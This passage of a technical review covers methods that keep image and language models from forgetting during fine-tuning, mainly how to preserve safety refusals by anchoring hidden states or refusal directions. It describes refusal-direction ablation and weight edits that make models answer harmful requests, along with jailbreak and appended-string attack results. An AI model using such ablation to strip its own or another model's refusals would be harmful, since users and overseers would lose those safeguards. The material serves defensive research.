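After ten rounds of new classes, LUCIR beat iCaRL, a standard method of the time, by more than 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and by more than 13 points on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In the paper's ablation, which added the components one at a time, switching from the angle penalty to the feature penalty helped. But LUCIR also corrects the imbalance between plentiful new images and scarce old ones, and it keeps 20 images of each old class, so the feature anchor accounts for only part of the gain.

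### Matching the layers in between

*PODNet* (Douillard, Cord and colleagues, 2020) extended the anchor from the final features to every stage of the network. Each stage produces grids of activations laid out like the image. PODNet squares the activations, adds them up along each row and each column, and matches these sums rather than the individual cells, so activity can shift within a grid as long as the row and column totals stay the same.

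Their ablation started from a network trained on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the other 50 one at a time. All runs kept 20 images per old class. The score is accuracy on all classes learned so far, averaged over the run.

| What the anchor matches | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% |
| Final features | 53.3% |
| Intermediate activations, cell by cell | 42.2% |
| Final features, and intermediate activations cell by cell | 49.7% |
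| Intermediate activations, row and column sums | 61.4% |
| Final features, and row and column sums | 61.4% |

Anchoring the intermediate layers helped more than anchoring the final one, but only in the looser form. Used alone, the exact form was barely better than no anchor, and adding it to the final-feature anchor made results worse. Douillard and colleagues tuned the strength λ for each alternative, so a bad setting probably doesn't explain this. They attribute it to exact matching leaving the network too little freedom to learn.

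They also varied the number of old images stored for replay. With 20 images per old class, PODNet scored 58.0% when it classified with its own output layer, while BiC, a method that anchors the outputs, scored 47.1%. With 200 of the 500 available images per class, the scores were 67.6% and 67.5%. The feature anchor partly substituted for old data, and its advantage over BiC disappeared once there was enough old data to train on.

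### LDIFS

The networks in these experiments were small and trained on modest labeled datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained much more broadly, on 400 million captioned images. Fine-tuning CLIP is closer to fine-tuning a language model, because the original training data is unavailable and nobody has a list of everything the model knows.

That makes forgetting hard to measure, so they used linear probes. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's features. For example, they trained one probe to classify traffic signs using the original CLIP's features and another using the fine-tuned model's features. If the second probe is less accurate, fine-tuning has removed or scrambled information that the first could use.

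Their anchor, LDIFS, collects features at five points spread through the network. In the main model, each point gives 50 tokens of 768 numbers. LDIFS scales the features from each point to length one, joins them into a single vector of 192,000 numbers, and penalizes its squared distance from the original model's vector for the same image. It needs no images beyond the fine-tuning data. Mukhoti and colleagues tried penalty strengths (λ) from 0.01 to 100 and chose λ = 10 based on accuracy on the new task rather than forgetting.

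The main alternative to feature anchors is L2-SP, which Xuhong Li and colleagues proposed in 2018. It works like EWC but penalizes changes to all the weights equally.

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten image tasks and probed each model on the others. They left ImageNet out of the probes, and for the model fine-tuned on ImageNet they also left out the two CIFAR sets. In the runs below, they first trained a new output layer on the frozen model, then trained the layer and the model together.

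| Fine-tuning task | Other tasks, plain | Other tasks, L2SP | Other tasks, LDIFS | New-task accuracy: plain / L2SP / LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 | 97.5 / 96.5 / 97.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 | 99.7 / 99.2 / 99.5 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 | 98.9 / 98.2 / 98.2 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | −2.27 | +0.66 | +0.90 | 95.6 / 94.1 / 95.1 |
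| Textures (DTD) | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 | 72.2 / 74.6 / 75.3 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 | 98.5 / 95.0 / 97.8 |
| ImageNet | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 | 82.1 / 80.8 / 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 | 97.7 / 97.7 / 97.2 |
| Cars | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 | 85.0 / 83.9 / 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.11 | +1.03 | +0.86 | 88.4 / 86.9 / 89.0 |
| Average | −2.59 | +0.29 | +0.86 | 91.6 / 90.7 / 91.7 |

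LDIFS caused the least forgetting on eight of the ten tasks, and L2SP caused the least on cars and CIFAR-100. Positive numbers mean the features became more useful for the other tasks, which happened surprisingly often.

In these results, most of the protection comes from having an anchor at all. L2SP alone raises the average from −2.59 to +0.29, and LDIFS does about half a point better. LDIFS has a clearer advantage on the new task, where L2SP loses almost a point on average and 3.5 points on traffic signs, while LDIFS loses nothing on average.

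L2SP is also more sensitive than LDIFS to the starting point. When Mukhoti and colleagues skipped the preliminary training and built the output layer from CLIP's text encodings of the class names, the average change on other tasks was −4.37 for plain fine-tuning, −1.56 for L2SP and +0.53 for LDIFS. The new starting point lowered L2SP's result by nearly two points and LDIFS's by a third of a point.

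Models trained with the LDIFS penalty ended farther from the original model in their weights than models trained with the L2SP penalty, but closer in their features. This is consistent with many weight changes being harmless.

The pattern also held for nine models of four kinds fine-tuned on ImageNet. Plain fine-tuning lowered scores on other tasks by 1.4 to 4.4 points, and larger models lost less than smaller ones of the same kind. LDIFS had the best result for every model, with changes from −0.94 to +0.22 points.

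It is less clear why exact matching of intermediate features worked here but failed in PODNet's ablation. A likely reason is that PODNet's network had seen only 50 classes of small photographs and still had to develop new features for the others. CLIP's features were already nearly good enough for most of the ten tasks, so keeping them in place did little to hinder learning. Safety-trained language models seem more like CLIP in this respect, at least on new tasks they can already partly do.

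### Several tasks in a row

Fine-tuning often happens more than once, and small amounts of forgetting could add up. Mukhoti and colleagues trained CLIP on three sequences of three tasks. Each sequence began with house numbers, continued with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or cars, and ended with aerial scenes. They compared LDIFS with five established continual-learning methods, including Learning without Forgetting and less-forgetting learning.

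On six datasets not used in training, the five older methods lost between 2.8 and 4.2 points, while LDIFS's change ranged from −0.23 to +0.23 points. On house numbers, the first task in each sequence, the older methods lost between 2.7 and 4.3 points and LDIFS lost between 0.2 and 0.7. LDIFS was also about as good as the best of the five on the final task. L2SP protected the six datasets fairly well, but it lost 4.5 and 6.1 points on house numbers in two of the three sequences.

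A further comparison used joint training, which is replay with unlimited storage: the model trains again on all the data from earlier tasks whenever a new task arrives. Joint training lost only 0.02 to 0.23 points on house numbers, but it lost 4.7 to 5.0 points on the six outside datasets, about as much as plain fine-tuning. Replay preserved only what was in the replayed data, whereas the feature anchor preserved abilities for which Mukhoti and colleagues had supplied no examples.

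### Features on images outside the training data

That last result matters most for safety. If it carried over to language models, a customer could fine-tune on math problems, compute the penalty on those same problems, and preserve the model's refusals without collecting any harmful requests.

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, applied the LDIFS penalty to those images only, and measured how far the features moved on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. The features stayed close to the original model's on all three. Plain fine-tuning on satellite images lowered accuracy by 4.35 points on traffic signs and 4.45 on house numbers, while fine-tuning with LDIFS raised it by 1.98 and 3.03. Satellite images don't look much like road signs, so this is a stronger test than one in which both datasets contain similar photographs.

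The number of constraints may help to explain the result. The satellite dataset has 19,600 training images, and LDIFS compares 192,000 numbers for each image, or about 3.8 billion in total. CLIP's image encoder has fewer than 100 million weights. Many of the numbers are redundant, but there are about forty for every weight, so the weights can change in few ways without altering the features. A developer would need around 17 million tokens of anchor text to reach the same ratio with an 8-billion-parameter language model that is fully fine-tuned and anchored at five layers. A thousand Alpaca examples contain about 140,000 tokens.

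The measure itself also gives reason for doubt. Each probe is a new classifier, trained afterward on whatever features the model has, so it shows that information about traffic signs is still present but not that the model would still act on it. That distinction matters for safety because refusal is a behavior. The damaged model that Guo and colleagues studied still computed a signal favoring refusal but complied anyway, and it might well have received a good score on a probe for harmful requests.

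### Why several layers

Mukhoti and colleagues also tried LDIFS on the last layer's features alone. This was clearly worse in the satellite experiment, and the distance measured across all five points did not stay low. They infer that some of CLIP's knowledge is in earlier layers and needs protection there. Two other results are consistent with this. Less-forgetting learning, which anchors only the top layer, lost 3.6 to 3.8 points on the outside datasets in the three-task sequences, not much less than the 4.1 to 4.2 points lost by Learning without Forgetting, which anchors the outputs. PODNet also did better with only its intermediate anchor than with only its final-feature anchor.

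A penalty on the last layer constrains earlier layers only through their effect on the final features of the anchor images. Two early changes that cancel out on satellite images incur no penalty, but they may not cancel out on traffic signs. Anchoring each stage separately rules out most such combinations. Alssum and colleagues nevertheless anchored only the last hidden state in their safety experiments, and there is conflicting evidence on whether that is enough to preserve refusals.

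### Hidden-state drift in language models

Mukhoti and colleagues worked only with image encoders and left language models to later research, although a safety comparison has since included LDIFS. Outside safety, some recent work on language models instead uses the same quantity to decide which weights to train.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, split each weight matrix into channels. A channel responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in its output, with a certain strength. Before training begins, their method, SVC, scores every channel twice. The benefit is the size of the new task's gradient on the channel's directions. The cost is how much the expected change ΔW would disturb the layer's output on ordinary text:

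cost = E ‖ΔW x‖² = tr( ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ )

Here x is the layer's input and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over a public collection of unlabeled text. For a single layer with fixed inputs, this exactly equals the squared distance that a feature anchor penalizes, even for large changes. SVC then trains the directions of the channels that offer enough benefit to justify changing them. It keeps the other channels' directions fixed and lets the strengths of all channels change.

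On four families of language models and eight tasks, SVC kept more of the original abilities than other methods that train few weights, while learning the new tasks well. This indirectly supports feature anchors, because it suggests that hidden-state drift is a useful warning of forgetting in language models too. But SVC applies no penalty during training, and it scores each layer as though the earlier layers had not changed. Its reference text is also general, so a developer who wanted to protect refusals would presumably need text that includes harmful requests.

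### What a reference signal can preserve

The most direct challenge to anchoring on the new data comes from machine translation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) compared eleven ways to reduce forgetting and grouped them by whether their reference signal is separate data, the model's output probabilities on the new data, or the original weights. They argue that this signal limits what a method can preserve.

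Their main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs, then measured losses in general ability and in control over translation. General ability was the average score on eight benchmarks in areas such as math, coding and reasoning. Control over translation was whether the model still obeyed requests for a formal tone, masculine or feminine forms, or a shorter or longer text.

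| Method | Translation quality (COMET) | General ability | Translation controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Output KL on the translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| EWC, importance from general instructions | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, importance from control examples | 87.0 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
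| Selective pull toward the original weights (SPD) | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| Replay of general and control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same replay with differently worded requests | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

Output KL recovered 2 of the 11 points of lost general ability and none of the lost control. Scholz and colleagues attribute this to the anchor prompts, which were all sentences to translate, a task on which the model has to change anyway. Stronger settings were available, but in their earlier tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, these preserved more only by making the model learn less.

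EWC preserved nearly all the general ability but almost none of the formality control, even when weight importance was estimated on formality-control examples. Scholz and colleagues hypothesize that translation training barely affects the weights used for math and coding, so a weak penalty is enough to preserve them, whereas every training example pushes on the weights behind formality because those weights are used on translation prompts. They did not track individual weights and present this explanation as untested.

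Replay helped preserve the controls, but the benefit was narrow. When gender examples were replayed, the model followed gender requests 77.9% of the time instead of 17.8%, but its formality score slipped below that of plain fine-tuning. Most of the benefit disappeared when the replayed requests were worded differently from the test requests, which suggests that the model had partly memorized the prompts.

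None of the eleven methods anchors hidden states. If the argument about reference signals is right, LDIFS should fail in the same way as output KL, because it also uses only the new data, but it did not fail on images. This may be because the two penalties measure different things. LDIFS keeps five sets of internal features close to their original values and leaves the new output layer free to learn the task from them. Output KL in a language model directly opposes the new learning, so the penalty must be weak to be useful. The two teams also measured forgetting differently, which may explain the results instead. Scholz and colleagues tested whether the model obeyed a request for formality, and a linear probe might still have detected that request in the hidden states of a model that ignored it. Testing LDIFS on the translation task and scoring it by behavior would help to separate these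 explanations.

The contrast between general ability and translation control also suggests that some refusals will be harder to protect than others. Grade-school math data contains no harmful requests, so the refusals of a model fine-tuned on it may be like the translation model's coding skill, which a moderate anchor could preserve. Refusals would be harder to protect in a model fine-tuned to translate anything it receives. If that model should still decline to translate instructions for making a weapon, it has to refuse the same kind of prompt that its training data teaches it to answer.

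## Can a model be held to its original refusal direction?

LDIFS and similar feature anchors penalize any change in a hidden state, whether or not it affects safety. If refusals depend on only a few of the 4,096 directions in which a hidden state can move, a developer could penalize movement along those few and leave the rest free for the new task. Interpretability researchers have found directions that control refusal, and several teams have built anchors that use them.

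### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its hidden states at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. At every layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

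r = mean hidden state on harmful requests − mean hidden state on harmless requests

This produced one candidate vector for each layer and position. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model little.

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length one, written r̂, and took away each hidden state's component along it:

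h ← h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

The number r̂ᵀh is the projection of the hidden state h onto the refusal direction. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and give harmful answers. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

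The removal can also be made permanent by editing the weights. After this edit, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 79.2% of harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 7.0%. Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

These interventions show that the direction influences refusal rather than just correlating with it. But Arditi and colleagues worked on finished models, so their results don't show what happens to the direction during later fine-tuning.

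### How far the direction drifts

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. They recomputed the direction at each layer, using the last token of the prompt, and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The cosine is 1 if the direction has not turned and 0 if it has turned by 90 degrees.

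The refusal direction drifted throughout training in all three models. It drifted fastest in the first pass, when the training loss is high and the weight updates are therefore large. The drift grew with depth in the two Llama models and was greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2, but it was strong near the output in every model.

### A penalty on the projection

Du and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift with a method called ProCon, short for projection constraint. It takes r̂ from the reference model at each layer and keeps it fixed. For every answer token in the training data, it penalizes the change in the projection:

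penalty = Σ over layers and answer tokens of | r̂ᵀh(x) − r̂ᵀh₀(x) |

Fixing the direction in advance avoids having to re-estimate it during fine-tuning, which can be unreliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which describes a different defense based on the refusal direction, reports that re-estimation produced a very unstable vector that often failed the tests of adding and removing it.

ProCon anchors one number per token at each layer, whereas a whole-state anchor would anchor 4,096. In the earlier toy model, the first coordinate is the refusal score, so r̂ is (1, 0). Moving from (2, 0) to (2, 2) leaves refusal unchanged and has no penalty under ProCon. The penalty is 2 for moving from (2, 0) to (0, 0), which weakens refusal. Under a whole-state anchor, the penalty is 4 for either move.

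The direction can still turn despite the penalty. Suppose harmful requests average (2, 0) and harmless ones (−2, 0), and fine-tuning moves these averages to (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Their projections onto the old direction are unchanged, but the difference between them is now (4, 4), which points 45° away from the old one. In practice, Du and colleagues found that ProCon reduced the drift in all three models, most clearly in the deeper layers.

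Of the several versions tested, the steady version applies a light penalty throughout training, with λ at 0.1 or 0.2. Raising λ to 1 or 2 made the models safer but reduced their gains on the new task, so the direction seems to be somewhat useful for reasoning problems as well as for refusal. The early-phase version therefore applies the strong penalty only at the start, for about four passes in the Llama models and sixteen in Qwen2, followed by the usual ten passes of plain fine-tuning.

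Du and colleagues also added 1,000 safety samples to the training data. Ordinary instructions cluster at the harmless end of the direction, so a penalty computed only on them may only weakly constrain the harmful end. With these samples, the early phase needed half as many passes.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate, averaged over six test sets, and then accuracy on 500 reasoning problems. Two of the test sets contain plain harmful requests, and four contain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

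| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Steady penalty | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong early phase | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Steady penalty and safety samples | 17.0% / 66.8% | 12.5% / 76.8% | 21.2% / 75.8% |
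| Strong early phase and safety samples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The full method brings all three models most of the way back to their original safety with almost no loss of accuracy, but the penalty's own contribution varies a lot. On Llama 3, the steady penalty alone leaves the attack success rate at 62.7%, and adding the safety samples lowers it by 50 points. Du and colleagues tested the samples without the penalty only on Llama 2, where the attack success rate was 35.3%, so both parts helped on that model. On Llama 3, a rival method called SWAT, which puts more of the early training on modules that affect safety less, reached 11.0% with the same samples, within two points of ProCon.

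Du and colleagues' method of counting attacks may also overstate the benefit of the safety samples. They counted an attack as failed if the answer contained one of a list of stock refusal phrases, and training on refusals teaches a model such phrases. They also had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. On Llama 2, adding the samples to the early-phase version lowered the attack success rate from 20.5% to 12.9%, but the harmfulness score rose from 1.39 to 1.44. On Llama 3, the score fell from 2.36 to 1.36, so the improvement there is not just in wording.

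On grade-school math, the method lowered Llama 2's attack success rate from 51.4% to 9.5%, with accuracy at 32.0% instead of 32.2%. It also worked when Du and colleagues poisoned the reasoning data with 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Plain fine-tuning on that data gave an attack success rate of 67.1%. The steady penalty lowered it to 56.0%, the safety samples alone to 46.4%, the strong early phase to 39.8%, and the early phase and samples together to 15.2%.

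### Does the drift cause the loss of safety?

Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main causes of the safety loss, because their penalty reduces both. But the penalty could reduce each separately. The model learns part of the task during the tightly constrained early phase, so its training loss may already be lower when unconstrained training begins. Later updates could then be smaller, and smaller updates might do less damage to refusals, however refusals work.

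Applying the same penalty to a random direction would help test whether the choice of direction matters, but Du and colleagues did not include that comparison. Holding one random direction out of 4,096 would presumably restrict training very little, which makes it more likely that the choice matters.

The strongest evidence against treating drift as the cause comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in three different orders. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. In those runs, they either trained the model on the supplied answers or anchored its logits to the reference model's. The table gives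 averages over the three orders.

| Training | Mistral: cosine to original direction | Mistral: ASR | Llama: cosine to original direction | Llama: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Logit anchor | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

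Training on the supplied answers turned the direction further than plain fine-tuning did, yet the models answered almost no harmful requests, so drift alone does not make a model unsafe. The logit anchor kept Mistral's direction almost unchanged, but Mistral still answered about half of the harmful requests, as it had before, so a stable direction is not enough to make a model safe. With both methods together, the cosine was still 0.960, but the attack success rate fell by 45 points. Models in the safest runs also refused more harmless requests. Mistral trained on the supplied answers refused 66.4% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 13.0%.

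Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each model's own recomputed direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 65% after plain fine-tuning, so the refusals that survived fine-tuning still mostly depended on a single direction. After training on the supplied answers, it eliminated only 6%. The new refusals must depend largely on something else, which could be a different direction or layer. The test used 60 prompts and one layer per model, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

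Adding the lost signal back is a more direct test of whether it matters. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of published medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B without further training. The edit amplifies a layer's output along the original model's refusal direction, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests. After the edit, the financial Gemma model answered 7.0% of harmful finance requests, down from 71.8%, while wrongful refusals of ordinary instructions rose by 1.3 points. The gains on Llama 2 were less even. In the legal version, an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to each request succeeded 43% of the time, down from 66%, and in the financial version two of the attacks worked as well as before.

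The original direction also worked better than one recomputed from the fine-tuned model. In a simpler form of the edit on the medical Llama 2, the original direction cut the success rate of the appended-string attack from 31% to 4%, while the recomputed one cut it only to 25%. On harmful requests, the edited layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller in the fine-tuned model than in the original model. Almost none of this drop came from changes to the layer's own weights, so it began in earlier layers.

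This shows that later layers still respond to the old direction after fine-tuning, and that strengthening it restores refusals. But adding the direction can make even an undamaged model refuse more, so the result doesn't quite establish that the weakening caused the original loss. Other defenses reduce drift and restore refusals together, which is consistent with a causal link but doesn't prove one. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning code models on harmful examples turned their harmfulness direction by 54.4° on average, a cosine of about 0.58. With the paper's defense, SafeHold, the direction turned by 20.4°, and five models regained 63 to 83% of the lost probability of opening with a refusal.

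Ordinary fine-tuning probably weakens refusals partly by weakening the signal along the original direction. But the angle between the original direction and one recomputed after fine-tuning is a poor measure of safety, so a developer who monitors only that angle could reject a safe model or approve an unsafe one.

### Protecting several directions at once

Anchoring a single direction may not be enough to preserve refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes a 2025 finding by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues that refusal depends on a "concept cone", a set of directions, including combinations of them, any of which can control refusal. An anchor on one direction would leave the rest of the cone free to change.

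Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect the whole subspace that contains the cone. They leave all the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit the hidden states at selected layers and tokens. Without the penalty, this is an existing technique called representation fine-tuning. Before training, they extract the refusal directions from the safety-trained model and store them as the columns of a matrix B, at right angles to each other and of length one. If a module changes a hidden state from h to h̃, the penalty is

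‖BBᵀ(h̃ − h)‖²

Multiplying by BBᵀ keeps only the part of the edit that lies within the refusal subspace, so the modules can change the hidden state freely in all other directions. As in ProCon, the penalty uses the downstream data, and harmful requests are needed only to find the directions.

The formula compares each hidden state with its value just before the edit, not with its value in the reference model. If a module at an early layer makes an edit outside the refusal subspace, and later layers turn it into a change inside the subspace, the penalty would cover neither the edit nor the change. This gap could matter because Chhabra and colleagues traced the lost signal to earlier layers.

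In their main test, Asif and Amiri trained models on ten harmful examples. They compared RefusalGuard with LoRA and two methods that reshape hidden states to make harmful answers less likely, Circuit Breaker and RepBend. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, with attack success rates given as a range over three benchmarks.

| Method | ASR | Grade-school math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69.0–75.0% | 76.0% |
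| Circuit Breaker | 21.5–27.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 10.5–14.5% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard was the safest method by a wide margin, but also the least accurate. The ordering was the same on Gemma-2-9B, where RefusalGuard's math accuracy was 60.4%, ten points below LoRA's. The pattern also held for Gemma-2-2B and two Qwen models.

With harmless data the cost was smaller. Here the only comparison is with LoRA.

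| Harmless data for Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

In these comparisons, RefusalGuard differs from LoRA both in using the penalty and in training hidden-state edits instead of weights. Asif and Amiri isolate the penalty's effect by varying its strength, λ, while keeping the edits. Without the penalty, Llama's attack success rate was 41%. It fell to 27% at λ = 0.01, 12% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.5, while the average score on useful tasks fell from 78.1% to 77.9%, 77.2% and 74.9%. Because the penalty restricts only a small subspace, the steady drop in attack success suggests that these directions matter and that the safety gain does not come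 simply from learning less.

The accuracy figures call for some caution because Asif and Amiri describe exact match as stricter than accuracy, yet every method scores higher on exact match than on accuracy in grade-school math. They also did not compare RefusalGuard with ProCon, so their results don't show how much using several directions improves on using one.

### Weighting the directions

Directions within a safety subspace may not be equally important. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, an AAAI symposium paper, that existing anchors of this kind wrongly penalize them all equally. They studied guard models, language models trained to screen requests before they reach another model. Customers fine-tune guard models too, for example to recognize harmful requests in their own field.

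Their method, FW-SSR, begins with 80 harmful and harmless prompts. From the reference model's hidden states it extracts the 32 directions per layer with the most variation, after amplifying the difference between the two group means so that this difference dominates. During fine-tuning, it runs both models on these prompts and penalizes movement along each direction with its own weight Fⱼ:

penalty = Σⱼ ( Fⱼ × movement along direction j )²

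The weights are supposed to reflect curvature, or how sensitive the model's output is to a change along each direction, as the Fisher information does in EWC. But Hossain and colleagues estimate them as the average squared projection of the hidden state onto each direction, scaled so that the weights average 1. This measures how large the hidden state is along a direction, without using any gradient of the output. A direction with consistently large values would get a heavy weight even if it had no effect on later layers.

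FW-SSR also adjusts λ, the strength of the penalty, every 20 steps. λ rises if the gradients of the task loss and the penalty point in opposite directions, and falls if they align. After smoothing, no adjustment exceeds 2.5%, so λ changes slowly.

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples for three passes. They measured refusal by looking for keywords in the answers to 20 harmful prompts, so each prompt accounts for five percentage points of the refusal rate.

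| Guard model | Refusal rate: original → plain → FW-SSR | Drift in safety subspace: plain → FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% → 0% → 75% | 48.6 → 30.4 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 5% → 15% → 25% | 46.0 → 38.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% → 5% → 20% | 17.2 → 17.2 |

Granite Guardian lost all its refusals, and FW-SSR recovered most of them. The test is a poor fit for the other two models. The original LlamaGuard refused one prompt in 20, and 90% of its outputs matched neither the refusal nor the compliance keywords.

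A larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks, with LlamaGuard as the judge, is more informative. Plain fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, while FW-SSR lowered it to 3.6%. Both tests compare FW-SSR only with unprotected fine-tuning, not with a version that uses equal weights. The results therefore support anchoring a safety subspace but provide no evidence that the weighting helps.

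These figures are further evidence that drift alone is a poor guide to safety. WildGuard drifted the least of the three models, yet its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. FW-SSR made WildGuard much safer while leaving its drift almost unchanged. With FW-SSR, Granite Guardian recovered most of its refusals, although its drift was still 63% as large as under plain fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues argue that safety depends on whether the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests stay apart. In Granite Guardian's last layer, the distance between the two groups was 12.2 originally, 0 after plain fine-tuning and 11.4 with FW-SSR. This doesn't fully explain WildGuard's lost refusals, since its distance fell only from 11.0 to 7.9. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning disrupted how WildGuard uses its hidden states.

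### Directions nobody measured

An anchor on selected directions can protect only what the chosen prompts reveal. The 80 prompts for the guard models contain 38 different harmful requests. On physical harm, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 0% to 10% with FW-SSR but stayed at 0% with plain fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues attribute the increase to thin coverage of physical harm in their prompts. This explanation is plausible, but the percentages suggest that the category has only about ten test prompts, so the increase may come from a single answer.

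*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, is unclear, or requires an ability the model lacks. Each kind has a distinct direction, although the directions for safety and content policy are more similar to each other than to the rest. Adding any of these directions affects behavior in much the same way, but removing one leaves other components of refusal in place. A vector that works well when added to a model may therefore not capture everything an anchor has to preserve.

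The choice of token also matters. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it. The loss from an anchor on the harmfulness direction could therefore stay near zero even when the model stops refusing.

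A difference between means can also miss features that affect refusal. Suppose a toy model's refusal score is its first coordinate minus its second. Harmful requests average (2, 0) and harmless ones (−2, 0), so the difference between them is (4, 0) and the refusal direction is (1, 0). The second coordinate affects refusal just as strongly, but it drops out of the difference because both groups have the same value there. Suppose fine-tuning then raises the second coordinate by 2 on every request, as it might if the new data rewarded compliance in general. Harmful requests move to (2, 2), and the refusal probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50. ProCon's penalty is zero, and the recomputed direction is still (1, 0), so the measured drift is also zero.

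Something similar may have happened in the model that Guo and colleagues damaged, where a signal favoring compliance outweighed the signal favoring refusal. Anchoring only the refusal signal would not stop the compliance signal from growing. It also would not necessarily prevent emergent misalignment, which can appear with little change in refusals and may depend on directions for character traits, known as persona vectors.

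Anchoring the whole hidden state would penalize the shift in the toy example, but it would also penalize changes that the new task needs. These experiments leave unclear how much that would hurt a language model's performance on the new task, because none of the three teams compared its selective anchor with one on the whole state. On harmless data, ProCon's full method lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy compared with plain fine-tuning, and RefusalGuard lost 1.7 to 3.7 points compared with LoRA, depending on the model and the task. A broader anchor would have to keep its losses similarly small to match them.

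## Which layer should be anchored?

Anchoring the whole hidden state restricts a model more than anchoring a few directions, but a developer can limit the restriction by anchoring it in very few places. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) penalizes changes only in the last layer at the last token of the prompt, and only for a handful of harmful requests. In its experiments, this protected refusals far better than anchoring any earlier layer. The result seems to conflict with the image experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which anchoring the last layer alone was not enough.

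### One hidden state per harmful request

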